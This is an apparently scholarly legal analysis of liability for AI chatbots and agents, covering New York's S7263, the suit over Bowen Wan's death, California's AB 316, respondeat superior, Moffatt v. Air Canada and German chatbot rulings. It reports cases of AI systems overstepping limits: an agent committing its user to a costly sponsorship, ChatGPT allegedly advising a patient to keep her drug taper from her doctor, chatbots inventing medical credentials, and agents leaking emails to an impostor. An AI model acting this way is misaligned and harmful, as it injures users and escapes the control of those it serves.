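New York's S7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, concerns chatbots that do the work of licensed professionals. In its original form, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) prohibited anyone who runs a chatbot from letting it give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice "if taken by a natural person". The bill covered law, medicine, nursing, engineering and several other professions. Injured people could sue for their actual losses, and telling users that the chatbot was not human would not protect the company.

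The bill applied to deployers but not to outside developers that license technology to those deployers. A clinic that put a licensed chatbot on its website could be liable, but the model's developer could not. Rhode Island's bill would instead make the developer liable and leave the clinic's liability to existing law. Both bills would cover OpenAI for ChatGPT, because it develops the model and also runs the chatbot.

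Under the Rhode Island bill, a court would decide whether a person who gave the same advice as the AI would have been careless. Under the New York bill, it would decide only whether that person would have needed a license. Even good advice could therefore break the New York rule, but only someone who suffered a loss could recover damages.

Gonzalez (2026) defended the bill in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. A person who poses as a doctor faces criminal liability if their advice makes someone ill, and she argued that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical license. She said people could still get general information from a chatbot that did not present itself as a professional.

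The original text contained no such limit, as Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). A chatbot that openly described itself as a machine could still make its deployer liable, because the bill did not require a false claim. Roberts expected companies to respond by switching off legal help, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. He also criticized the bill for leaving "substantive" undefined and for making courts "pretend that a machine is a human lawyer".

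That last criticism would apply to every version of the human-equivalent test, but it is stronger here than in a negligence case, where a court can compare the agent's deletion of a folder with what a careful temp would have done. Imagining a chatbot as a person does not help a court decide whether an answer about eviction law is general information or legal practice, a line that is hard to draw for people too.

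In May 2026 the Senate amended the bill to match Gonzalez's description more closely. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The amendment presumes that operators know chatbots cannot lawfully practice, but it leaves unclear whether an operator must also know that its own chatbot is posing as a doctor.

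The amendment also removed injured people's right to sue. Instead, the state attorney general would enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", but a patient who took bad advice from a fake doctor could no longer use the bill to claim compensation. The bill is now a licensing rule that compares an AI's conduct with a human's, and it would do less to compensate victims than the human-equivalent test would.

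Pennsylvania is already trying to stop the same conduct under existing law. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the state sued Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with different personalities, for the unlawful practice of medicine. A state investigator had talked to a character called Emilie. Cooley (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Emilie claimed to have practiced psychiatry for seven years and gave a fake Pennsylvania license number.

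Neither chamber of the New York legislature has passed the bill. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that on June 1, 2026, the Assembly moved the companion bill, A6545, to the stage before a final vote, and that on June 5 the Senate sent its own bill to the Rules Committee. Both bills lapse at the end of 2026 if the legislature does not act.

### The suit over Bowen Wan's death

Some families are making the licensing argument in court without a new statute. On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT was "effectively practicing medicine without a license", according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

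WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that Wan had trouble with her memory and speech, and when she learned that she was losing her job, she feared these problems would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. The suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. She had seizures as she reduced the dose, and ChatGPT allegedly told her they were part of her recovery. At one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. Chat logs show that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to consult doctors. She died in February 2026, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

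Earlier suits against OpenAI made similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a man with a nervous system disorder and wrote him a recovery plan. After Sam Nelson died of an overdose, his family's complaint described ChatGPT's advice on drug doses as unlicensed medical practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* quotes his mother as saying, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes a suit in which Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, after a person who relied on ChatGPT brought two frivolous cases against the insurer.

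Even if a court accepts that ChatGPT practiced medicine, Wan's parents may still have to prove that its advice was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical license. New York's highest court held that his lack of a license did not prove that he had treated her badly. New York's legislature later changed the rule for medicine, and unlicensed practice that causes an injury is now evidence of negligence. Under either rule, the parents must also prove that the advice caused Wan's death.

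Wan's case is a useful test of how the two states' bills would work, although neither state's bill would apply to it. H 5224 would have excluded her because she was a user. H 8052 covers users, but it releases the developer from liability when the user intended the system's conduct. Wan asked for a schedule to reduce her dose, so OpenAI could argue that she intended ChatGPT to write one, and her parents would answer that she did not intend it to write a dangerous one. The original S7263 fits the case best, since a person who planned a patient's withdrawal from a prescription drug would probably need a license. The amended version would apply only if ChatGPT had posed as a doctor, and even then her parents could not sue under it.

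### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) acknowledged that nobody appeared to have used this defense in California and that it would probably fail. Supporters pointed out that Air Canada had tried a similar defense in a Canadian tribunal, and they did not want victims to wait for decades of litigation to settle the question.

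TechNet opposed this bill too, saying it would create strict liability and prevent defendants from arguing about foreseeability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This answers much of the complaint but makes the law harder to apply, because the defense it bars can be nearly the same in practice as one it allows. A developer may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

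The law does not solve the architect's main problem. In California she would still have to prove either that a company was itself at fault, for example because it tested the agent carelessly, or that the agent was a defective product. She would lose if she could prove only that a careful temp would have asked before deleting her folder.

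## Employer liability and whether it can cover an AI

The architect would have a much simpler case if a court treated the agent that deleted her plans as an employee of the accounting firm. The firm would owe her compensation because the agent was careless while doing the firm's work, and she would not have to prove a mistake by anyone at the firm or the developer. This would require an extension of *respondeat superior*, but not a new statute. Whether judges can extend the rule that far depends on what it requires and why it makes employers pay.

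### What a victim has to prove

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the victim has to prove that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee, committed a tort, and did so within the scope of employment.

Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, a worker is an employee if the employer has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work, even if the employer never uses that right or doesn't pay for the work. An independent contractor agrees to produce a result and decides how to do so. To tell the two apart, courts consider factors such as who supplies the tools, whether the worker earns a wage or a price for the job, and whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business. The assistant at the camping shop is an employee. The electrician who rewires the shop with his own tools for a fixed price is a contractor. If he carelessly starts a fire that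 spreads to the bakery next door, the baker can usually recover only from him, unless the shop was careless in choosing him or the work was unusually dangerous.

The label in a contract does not settle whether employer liability applies. Harper (2019), in *The Anglo-American Respondeat Superior Principle*, applies the reasoning behind employer liability to people who work through digital platforms and to people with several potential employers. Both situations raise problems that also arise with AI.

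An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a tort, so it does not pay for every accident at work. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist despite driving carefully, her employer is not liable.

Scope of employment covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. Under section 7.07, an employee leaves it by following an "independent course of conduct" that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a furniture mover who stops on the way to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself, and hits someone's car during the stop. A court would probably regard the ticket as a minor detour and hold the employer liable. If he had driven to the coast for the afternoon, he would have been outside the scope of employment, on what an English judge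 in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". Disobedience alone does not take an employee outside that scope. A driver who breaks the speed limit against orders to finish her round is still working for her employer.

Courts have more trouble with bizarre acts. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship in dry dock turned wheels on the dock wall. This opened valves that flooded the dock, and the ship slid off its blocks. He was hardly serving the government's purposes, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of running a ship. The Restatement's focus on the employee's purpose weighs against liability in such a case.

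### Why employers pay

An employer can usually afford to compensate someone for a serious injury, while an employee seldom can. It can also buy insurance and pass the cost on in its prices. Because it chooses, trains and supervises its staff, it can do more to prevent accidents than anyone except the employees themselves. Direct liability alone would give it less reason to prevent them, because it is hard to prove that the employer itself was at fault.

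Vicarious liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Suppose a well-run courier company makes a profit of $2 on each night delivery, and tired drivers' negligence causes an average of $3 of injury per delivery. The company will keep delivering at night if it pays only for its own negligence, but it will lose $1 on each delivery and stop if it also pays for its drivers' negligence. Vicarious liability can also be defended on grounds of fairness, because a company that profits from other people's work should bear the losses that such work typically causes.

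Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that this reasoning carries over to AI. An AI system owns nothing, so it is always "judgment-proof", the legal term for being unable to pay what a court orders. The threat of liability cannot make the system more careful, but it can influence the person or company in control, who can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, starts from fairness to the victim. When no human was at fault, he writes, ordinary tort law treats harm by an autonomous machine much like harm by a natural event and leaves the loss with the victim. He would make the deployer pay if the machine caused tortious harm in the course of its deployment.

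These are good reasons for wanting employer liability to cover AI. They do not show that the existing rule does so.

### A tort that nobody committed

English lawyers have recently given the clearest answer, which is that employer liability cannot cover an AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its statement on AI harms on July 7, 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the group, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists Abbott among the experts its drafters consulted.

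The taskforce reasons that one party can be vicariously liable only for another person who is liable in their own right. An AI tool is not a person and cannot be liable, so a company has no liability to take over. The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). An organization could still be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence in using an AI tool, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note in *New tech, old law part 2* (2026). If a junior accountant carelessly ran the agent on a server that held other people's files, the architect could sue the firm for the accountant's mistake but not for the agent's.

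American law starts from a similar position. Under a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, describes two ways around the problem. The "fictive" approach counts an AI as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The "actual" approach would impose legal duties on the AI itself, though it need not give the AI any rights. An AI that deleted the architect's folder would then have broken a duty of its own, in the same sense that a temp would have. Without one of these approaches, *respondeat superior* cannot apply, because the AI has committed no tort for an employer to answer for. The human-equivalent test takes the fictive approach.

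O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, at least for some purposes. He grants that the fictive approach is easy to adopt and fits the way people already talk, as when they say a chatbot infringed a copyright. But he expects the comparison to become strained as AI agents do things no human could do, and it cannot work for a law that applies only to machines. Suppose a state required AI agents to disclose that they are machines before they negotiate a price. No human could break that law, so imagining a human in the agent's place would never produce a violation. A legislature could avoid this limit by placing the duty on the company that deploys the agent and making the company pay for any breach, however careful it had been.

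Huberman also argues that the actual approach would let courts apply *respondeat superior* without further change. That seems too optimistic. In American law, agency is a relationship between persons who both agree to it. An AI with duties but no personhood could not agree to work for anyone, so courts would have to adapt the employment element too. Huberman recognizes this and proposes a new legal category for autonomous machines, which would be "pure legal agents" but not legal persons.

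The actual approach makes more sense as part of the larger project in *Law-Following AI*. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders, and an agent can follow the law only if some law applies to it. They regard this requirement as a complement to employer liability, especially in government work, where legal immunities often prevent victims from suing. A rule that only compensates victims doesn't need law that applies to the AI itself. Rhode Island's H 8052 specifies what the AI system must have done and makes the developer pay, without calling the system an employee or a wrongdoer.

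A court without such a statute could find some support in *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), in which a woman was hurt by her husband's carelessness while he was working for the defendant. New York law at that time did not let a wife sue her husband for a personal injury, and the company argued that it could not be liable if he was not. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that an employer can be liable for an employee whom the victim cannot sue, because the husband's immunity did not make his conduct lawful. O'Keefe makes a similar point about the king of England, whose acts people can sensibly call unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him. But a judge would have to extend *Schubert* to cover a chatbot, because the husband owed his wife reasonable care and a chatbot has no duty to anyone. The UK taskforce thinks that English law does not allow that extension.

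### The English alternative

The final UK statement describes another route for some victims. Under English law, a few duties are non-delegable, which means an organization remains responsible for them even if it gives the work to someone else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council, which was responsible for the school, would be liable for any negligence by the people running the lesson.

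The taskforce applies this to a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. The patient gets much the same result as under vicarious liability, without the court having to treat the tool as a person.

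But such duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin mention prisons, care homes and schools. An accounting firm does not owe one to a neighbor who keeps backups on its server, and a camping shop probably does not owe one to its customers.

It is also unclear what happens if both the hospital and the developer were careful. In *Woodland*, the council's liability depended on negligence by someone involved in the lesson. If a carefully built tool misses a tumor, a court would need another way to decide whether the patient's treatment fell short. It might ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumor, which is very close to the human-equivalent test.

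### Who the employer would be

Even if a court is willing to treat the agent's mistake as a tort, it still has to identify an employer. The accounting firm gave the instruction, a software firm may have fine-tuned the agent, and the developer trained the underlying model.

Lior identifies the principal, the party for whom an agent acts, as whoever controls the AI, and accepts that there may be more than one. Other scholars have compared AI systems to products, animals and slaves. She argues that all these comparisons lead back to finding the human in control, so the law may as well start with that question.

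Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, adds a second condition, that the company must benefit from the algorithm. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that corporations act through their employees because they control what employees do and benefit from it, and that the same is true of their algorithms. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, turns this into a test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it, and is then liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. The second condition excludes a party that has power over a system but little to gain from it, such as a regulator that can order a shutdown.

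Diamantis illustrates the need for his rule with the death of Wanda Holbrook. In 2015 a robot at a car parts plant in Michigan entered an area where it was not supposed to be and crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies. If an employee had been at the controls, he could have claimed that one of the companies had killed her. Instead, he had to look for some earlier careless act that led to her death. Four years after she died, none of the companies still in the case had settled.

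His test would have made the case simpler, but it might not have helped the family. The plant most clearly ran the robot and profited from it, but workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees and their families from suing an employer for negligence. The companies that designed and installed the robot would be "employers" only if they still had substantial control over it. The test works better for an outsider, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a company's delivery robot.

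The architect is also an outsider, but the test does not identify a single company as the agent's employer. The accounting firm benefits from the agent, chooses its tasks, decides which folders it can open and can switch it off. The developer earns a subscription fee and, unlike the firm, can change how the agent tells clutter from a backup. Both companies may therefore have enough control and benefit to qualify as employers.

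The Restatement's ordinary test would give a different answer. The firm controls what the agent does, while the developer's training largely determines how the agent does it. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes the use of AI agents similarly and draws on the test for independent contractors. Under that test, the firm resembles a customer who has hired a contractor, and it would usually owe the architect nothing. If a court treated the developer as the contractor's employer, the developer would pay, as it would under H 8052.

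Developers may also keep influencing an agent after they have sold it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that an agent nominally acts for its user while its developer persistently influences what it does, in ways that are largely hidden. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" and thinks agency law cannot adequately deal with them. If a user tells an agent to book the best hotel for under $200, and its developer has designed it to favor hotels that pay for referrals, the agent is also working for the developer without the user's knowledge. The worry is realistic, since Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite a study in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

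Lee would adapt agency law to cover shadow principals. Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic because agency law deals with one principal and one agent at a time, whereas the company that hosts the model, the firm that builds software around it and the suppliers of its tools all affect how it behaves. They also show that AI agents cannot reliably fulfill the duties that a human agent owes a principal, such as loyalty and obedience. This matters a great deal to a user whose agent books the wrong hotel, but less to an injured stranger, since an employer whose driver hits a cyclist is liable to her whether or not the driver was loyal.

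Courts also have more experience with divided control than this criticism suggests. In the English case *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The court held the harbor authority liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, even though the contract called the driver the hirer's employee. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), two firms were supervising a young worker when he broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both firms liable and split the damages equally between them.

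In the architect's case, *Mersey Docks* would support holding the developer liable, while *Viasystems* would support making both companies pay. Neither case fits perfectly. The supervisors in *Viasystems* were close enough to stop the young man, whereas a developer shapes an agent's behavior in advance and may never see the task. But the same is true of most staff training, and nobody thinks that excuses the employer.

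The result is harder to defend when the user is a private person. Under the Restatement, even an unpaid helper can be an employee, so a court that applied Lior's test might treat someone who runs a shopping agent at home as its employer. That person can start and stop the agent but cannot inspect its training, and is unlikely to have insurance that covers its torts. Several of the usual reasons for employer liability would support holding the developer liable instead. Cheong and colleagues reject the doctrine but accept the basic idea that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk.

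The UK taskforce reaches a similar view through direct liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's opinion that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm the system does by itself. But according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also concedes that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further.

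### When an AI leaves its task

Ramakrishnan doubts that vicarious liability would cover some of the worst things an AI agent might do. He imagines a user sending an agent online to buy party supplies. While shopping, the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. A court might hold the user and the developer liable if the fraud were closely connected with the shopping. Because it is not, he thinks that treating it as within the scope of the agent's employment would badly strain the doctrine. A human assistant who did this would be on what the law calls a frolic, and her employer would not be liable.

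The comparison is uncertain because a frolic is something employees do for themselves. Cheong and colleagues note that courts usually recognize conduct outside the scope of employment by human factors such as drunkenness, tiredness or a personal motive, none of which an AI agent has. A judge could conclude that everything the agent does while running is within scope, or could apply section 7.07 literally and conclude that conduct serving no purpose of the user is outside it. The second reading would deny compensation for the strangest malfunctions, which users and victims are least able to guard against.

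The first reading seems better. The scope rule exists because an employer hires a person for only part of the day and should not be liable for what that person does the rest of the time. In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady makes the related point that when a company builds its own AI, the AI's conduct is inseparable from the company's design and so cannot sensibly count as that of a rogue employee. The reasoning in *Bushey* would also support the first reading if courts regarded erratic behavior as a characteristic risk of running AI agents. That reasoning would then be relevant to the models that broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

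Going beyond instructions is more common than abandoning the task completely. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the agent had also lied to the organizers about his finances, the lie would have been within the scope of its employment, even though he never authorized it, because the lie would have served the purpose he had given the agent. Whether the sponsorship agreement bound him is a separate question of contract law.

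An AI agent may also take instructions from the wrong person. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. This case is easier because a receptionist who falls for the same trick is still doing her job, so her employer is liable if she was careless.

Vicarious liability is more clearly unavailable when a developer gives its model away. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uploads a model to a public website without taking any care to train it against harmful answers. A user downloads it to his own computer and asks it a question, and the model falsely says that an innocent man is a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan thinks the man should plausibly have a claim against the developer, but not through vicarious liability. The developer can no longer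 direct, correct or switch off that copy, so the model does not act on its behalf. He compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. If the young man later injures someone while working for another employer, the charity is not liable as his employer, even if it trained him badly.

Both defenders' tests require control, so they lead to the same conclusion. The user has control in this case, but making him pay for asking a question seems harsh, and he may have no money. A version of the human-equivalent test that makes the developer pay, as H 8052 does, avoids this problem, though H 8052 does not cover defamation. This works because the test borrows only the imagined human from employer liability and does not require the developer to have been in control when the harm occurred.

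### What employer liability would add

Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, grants that vicarious liability would help some victims who can't now recover under negligence. Suppose an AI agent told to keep an online business profitable defrauds a stranger. The developer may have been careless in releasing it, but a negligence claim would probably fail because people generally owe no duty of care to protect strangers from pure economic loss. Or suppose a shop uses an AI system to detain suspected thieves, and the system locks in an innocent customer. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most courts recognize no duty to avoid carelessly imprisoning someone. If the law attributed these acts to the AI and held a company liable for them, both victims could recover.

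He would still rather fill these gaps by widening the duty of care, partly because the party most at fault may be one that no court would call an employer. It could be a testing firm that grossly failed to check whether the model would imprison people, or a supplier of badly chosen training data. Under employer liability, the customer could still sue the testing firm separately for negligence, but her claim would fail for lack of a duty, just as it would now fail against the developer.

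## Companies held to what their chatbots say and decide

Courts have already held companies responsible for their customer-service chatbots without treating the chatbots as employees. In most of these cases, the judges treated the chatbot's words as the company's own, much as if they had appeared on a web page. In an American case on automated hiring, the judge asked whether employers had delegated part of their work to the company that supplied the software. Neither approach requires an employee who committed a tort, which is the requirement that stops *respondeat superior* from covering an AI.

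### Air Canada's refund rule

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

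The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. Besides the usual elements of negligence, a claimant must prove that the statement was untrue or misleading and that they reasonably relied on it. The tort is an exception to the courts' usual reluctance to compensate pure economic loss. The duty of care arises from the parties' relationship, in this case between an airline and its customer.

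Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The defense would be weak even if a human had given the information, since an airline is normally liable if a clerk carelessly misstates its fares. Rivers relied instead on the chatbot being part of the website. He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it over another.

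Rivers said less about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and he did not ask how a careful airline would have tested it. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A court might judge a clerk similarly if she contradicted the company's published refund policy. The result is close to what the human-equivalent test would produce, although the decision is formally based on the airline's own lack of care.

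Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision that analyzes the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also made the case easier by relying on contract terms it never produced. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step, because earlier cases had dealt with companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

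### A discount that no clerk could grant

Customers who want the company to keep its chatbot's promise need a contract. When a human makes the promise, courts applying agency law look at what authority that person had. Actual authority covers what the company has told or allowed its agent to do. Apparent authority arises when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may do something, even if the company has privately forbidden it.

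Suppose the camping shop sells a roof tent for $2,000 and lets its clerks take off at most 10 percent. A customer asks the shop's chatbot whether scout leaders get a discount. The chatbot promises her a 25 percent refund after purchase, so she pays the full price and then asks for her $500. She did not know about the 10 percent limit, and she had reason to believe the promise because the shop had chosen the chatbot to answer questions about prices and shops often take 25 percent off. If a clerk had made the same promise, the shop would probably owe her the $500 because the clerk had apparent authority. The shop would not have to honor a clerk's promise to sell the tent for $1, since no reasonable customer would think a clerk could agree to that.

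A court could reach the same results for the chatbot. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent, but that matters less here than in tort, because the court can treat the promise as the shop's own offer and ask whether a reasonable customer would have taken it seriously. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if nobody at the company knew its terms.

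If the customer sued for negligent misrepresentation instead, she might recover less. Damages for that tort are meant to put her where she would have been without the false statement. If she would have bought a similar tent elsewhere for $1,700, she has lost $300. If she would have bought the same tent at full price anyway, she has lost nothing.

Rivers stated this aim in *Moffatt*, but he awarded C$650.88, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. This gave Moffatt the deal the chatbot had described, as a successful contract claim would have. Yet Rivers had also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the promise of a lower fare.

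### Control over the chatbot

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, examined the defense of autonomy much more closely in May 2026. The defendant was a cosmetic medical practice whose managing doctors call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When a user asked whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the practice's chatbot answered yes. It later gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued to stop the practice from making these claims.

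The practice argued that no human had decided to give the answers, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities. The practice said the outside firm that built the chatbot had trained it only on the practice's own material, which contained no such errors. It also argued that it could not have foreseen the mistake and that people know AI is unreliable.

The court held that the answers were the practice's own commercial conduct, even if nobody controlled each one. The practice decided what the chatbot was for and could set limits on it. After the association complained, the practice had an instruction and a word filter added, and the false answers stopped. The judges compared the chatbot to an online contract generator, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to the company behind it in 2021. They also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.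 Doing so might have let the practice use the more lenient rules that protect an online marketplace when its sellers break the law. The practice would have lost under those rules too, because people considering cosmetic treatment obviously ask about doctors' qualifications, and it could have added the filter just as easily before launch.

The repair shows that a deployer can have real control over a chatbot that another company built. It does not prove that the practice could have foreseen these answers, because fixing a reported mistake is easier than predicting it. German unfair competition law has a separate rule that makes a business liable for the acts of its employees and contractors. The court applied that rule to the firm that set up the chatbot, but did not need it for the chatbot itself.

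The judges ordered the practice to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. No patient had to prove any harm. The court left open whether a company would also be responsible if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat chatbots like static web pages. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

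### Decisions about job applicants

A job applicant rejected by software has no claim for negligent misrepresentation, because he has not relied on anything the software told him. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. He says all of them rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday responded that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

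In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main claims against Workday to proceed. American laws against employment discrimination cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Lin reasoned that employers who let Workday's software reject applicants had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. A spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent merely because an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants, since the maker has no part in choosing among them. Lin saw no reason to distinguish between software that screens applicants and a person who reads their résumés in an office. That distinction would let employers escape much of anti-discrimination law by automating.

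This is closer to the human-equivalent test than the chatbot cases are, but Lin treats Workday as the agent and the software as only the means by which it does the work. Her reasoning lets applicants sue Workday directly without releasing the employers from liability. But it depends on statutes that mention agents, so it would not help a customer poisoned by carbon monoxide.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The remaining claims were for disparate impact, which means that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. Nobody has to have intended or even noticed the effect, so the court does not have to consider the software's state of mind. But it does need evidence about how the software treats many applicants, so comparing one of Mobley's rejections with a reasonable recruiter's decision would prove little.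 In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

### False claims about outsiders

A false answer can also harm someone who has never used the system. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court ruling of May 28, concerned Google's AI Overviews. Two related publishers complained about the AI summary shown for searches combining a company name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, and linked the publishers to companies they had no connection to. None of the web pages it cited made that link, and the first didn't mention the publishers.

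Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that, as a search engine, it did not have to act until it learned of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that its sources did not. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with its source pages. The judges also saw that if Google was not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since they could not sue the owners of the cited pages, who had never made the accusation.

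Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google says it designs its summaries to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said in June that it intended to appeal.

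The court issued an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but does not compensate the publishers. German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault. To obtain damages, the publishers would ordinarily have to prove intent or negligence. Much would then depend on whether the court looked for that fault in Google's conduct or in the conduct of an imagined human writer.

### Fault when nobody knew of the statement

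American defamation suits usually seek money, so the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault in communicating a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When an AI produces the statement, often nobody at the company saw it before a user did.

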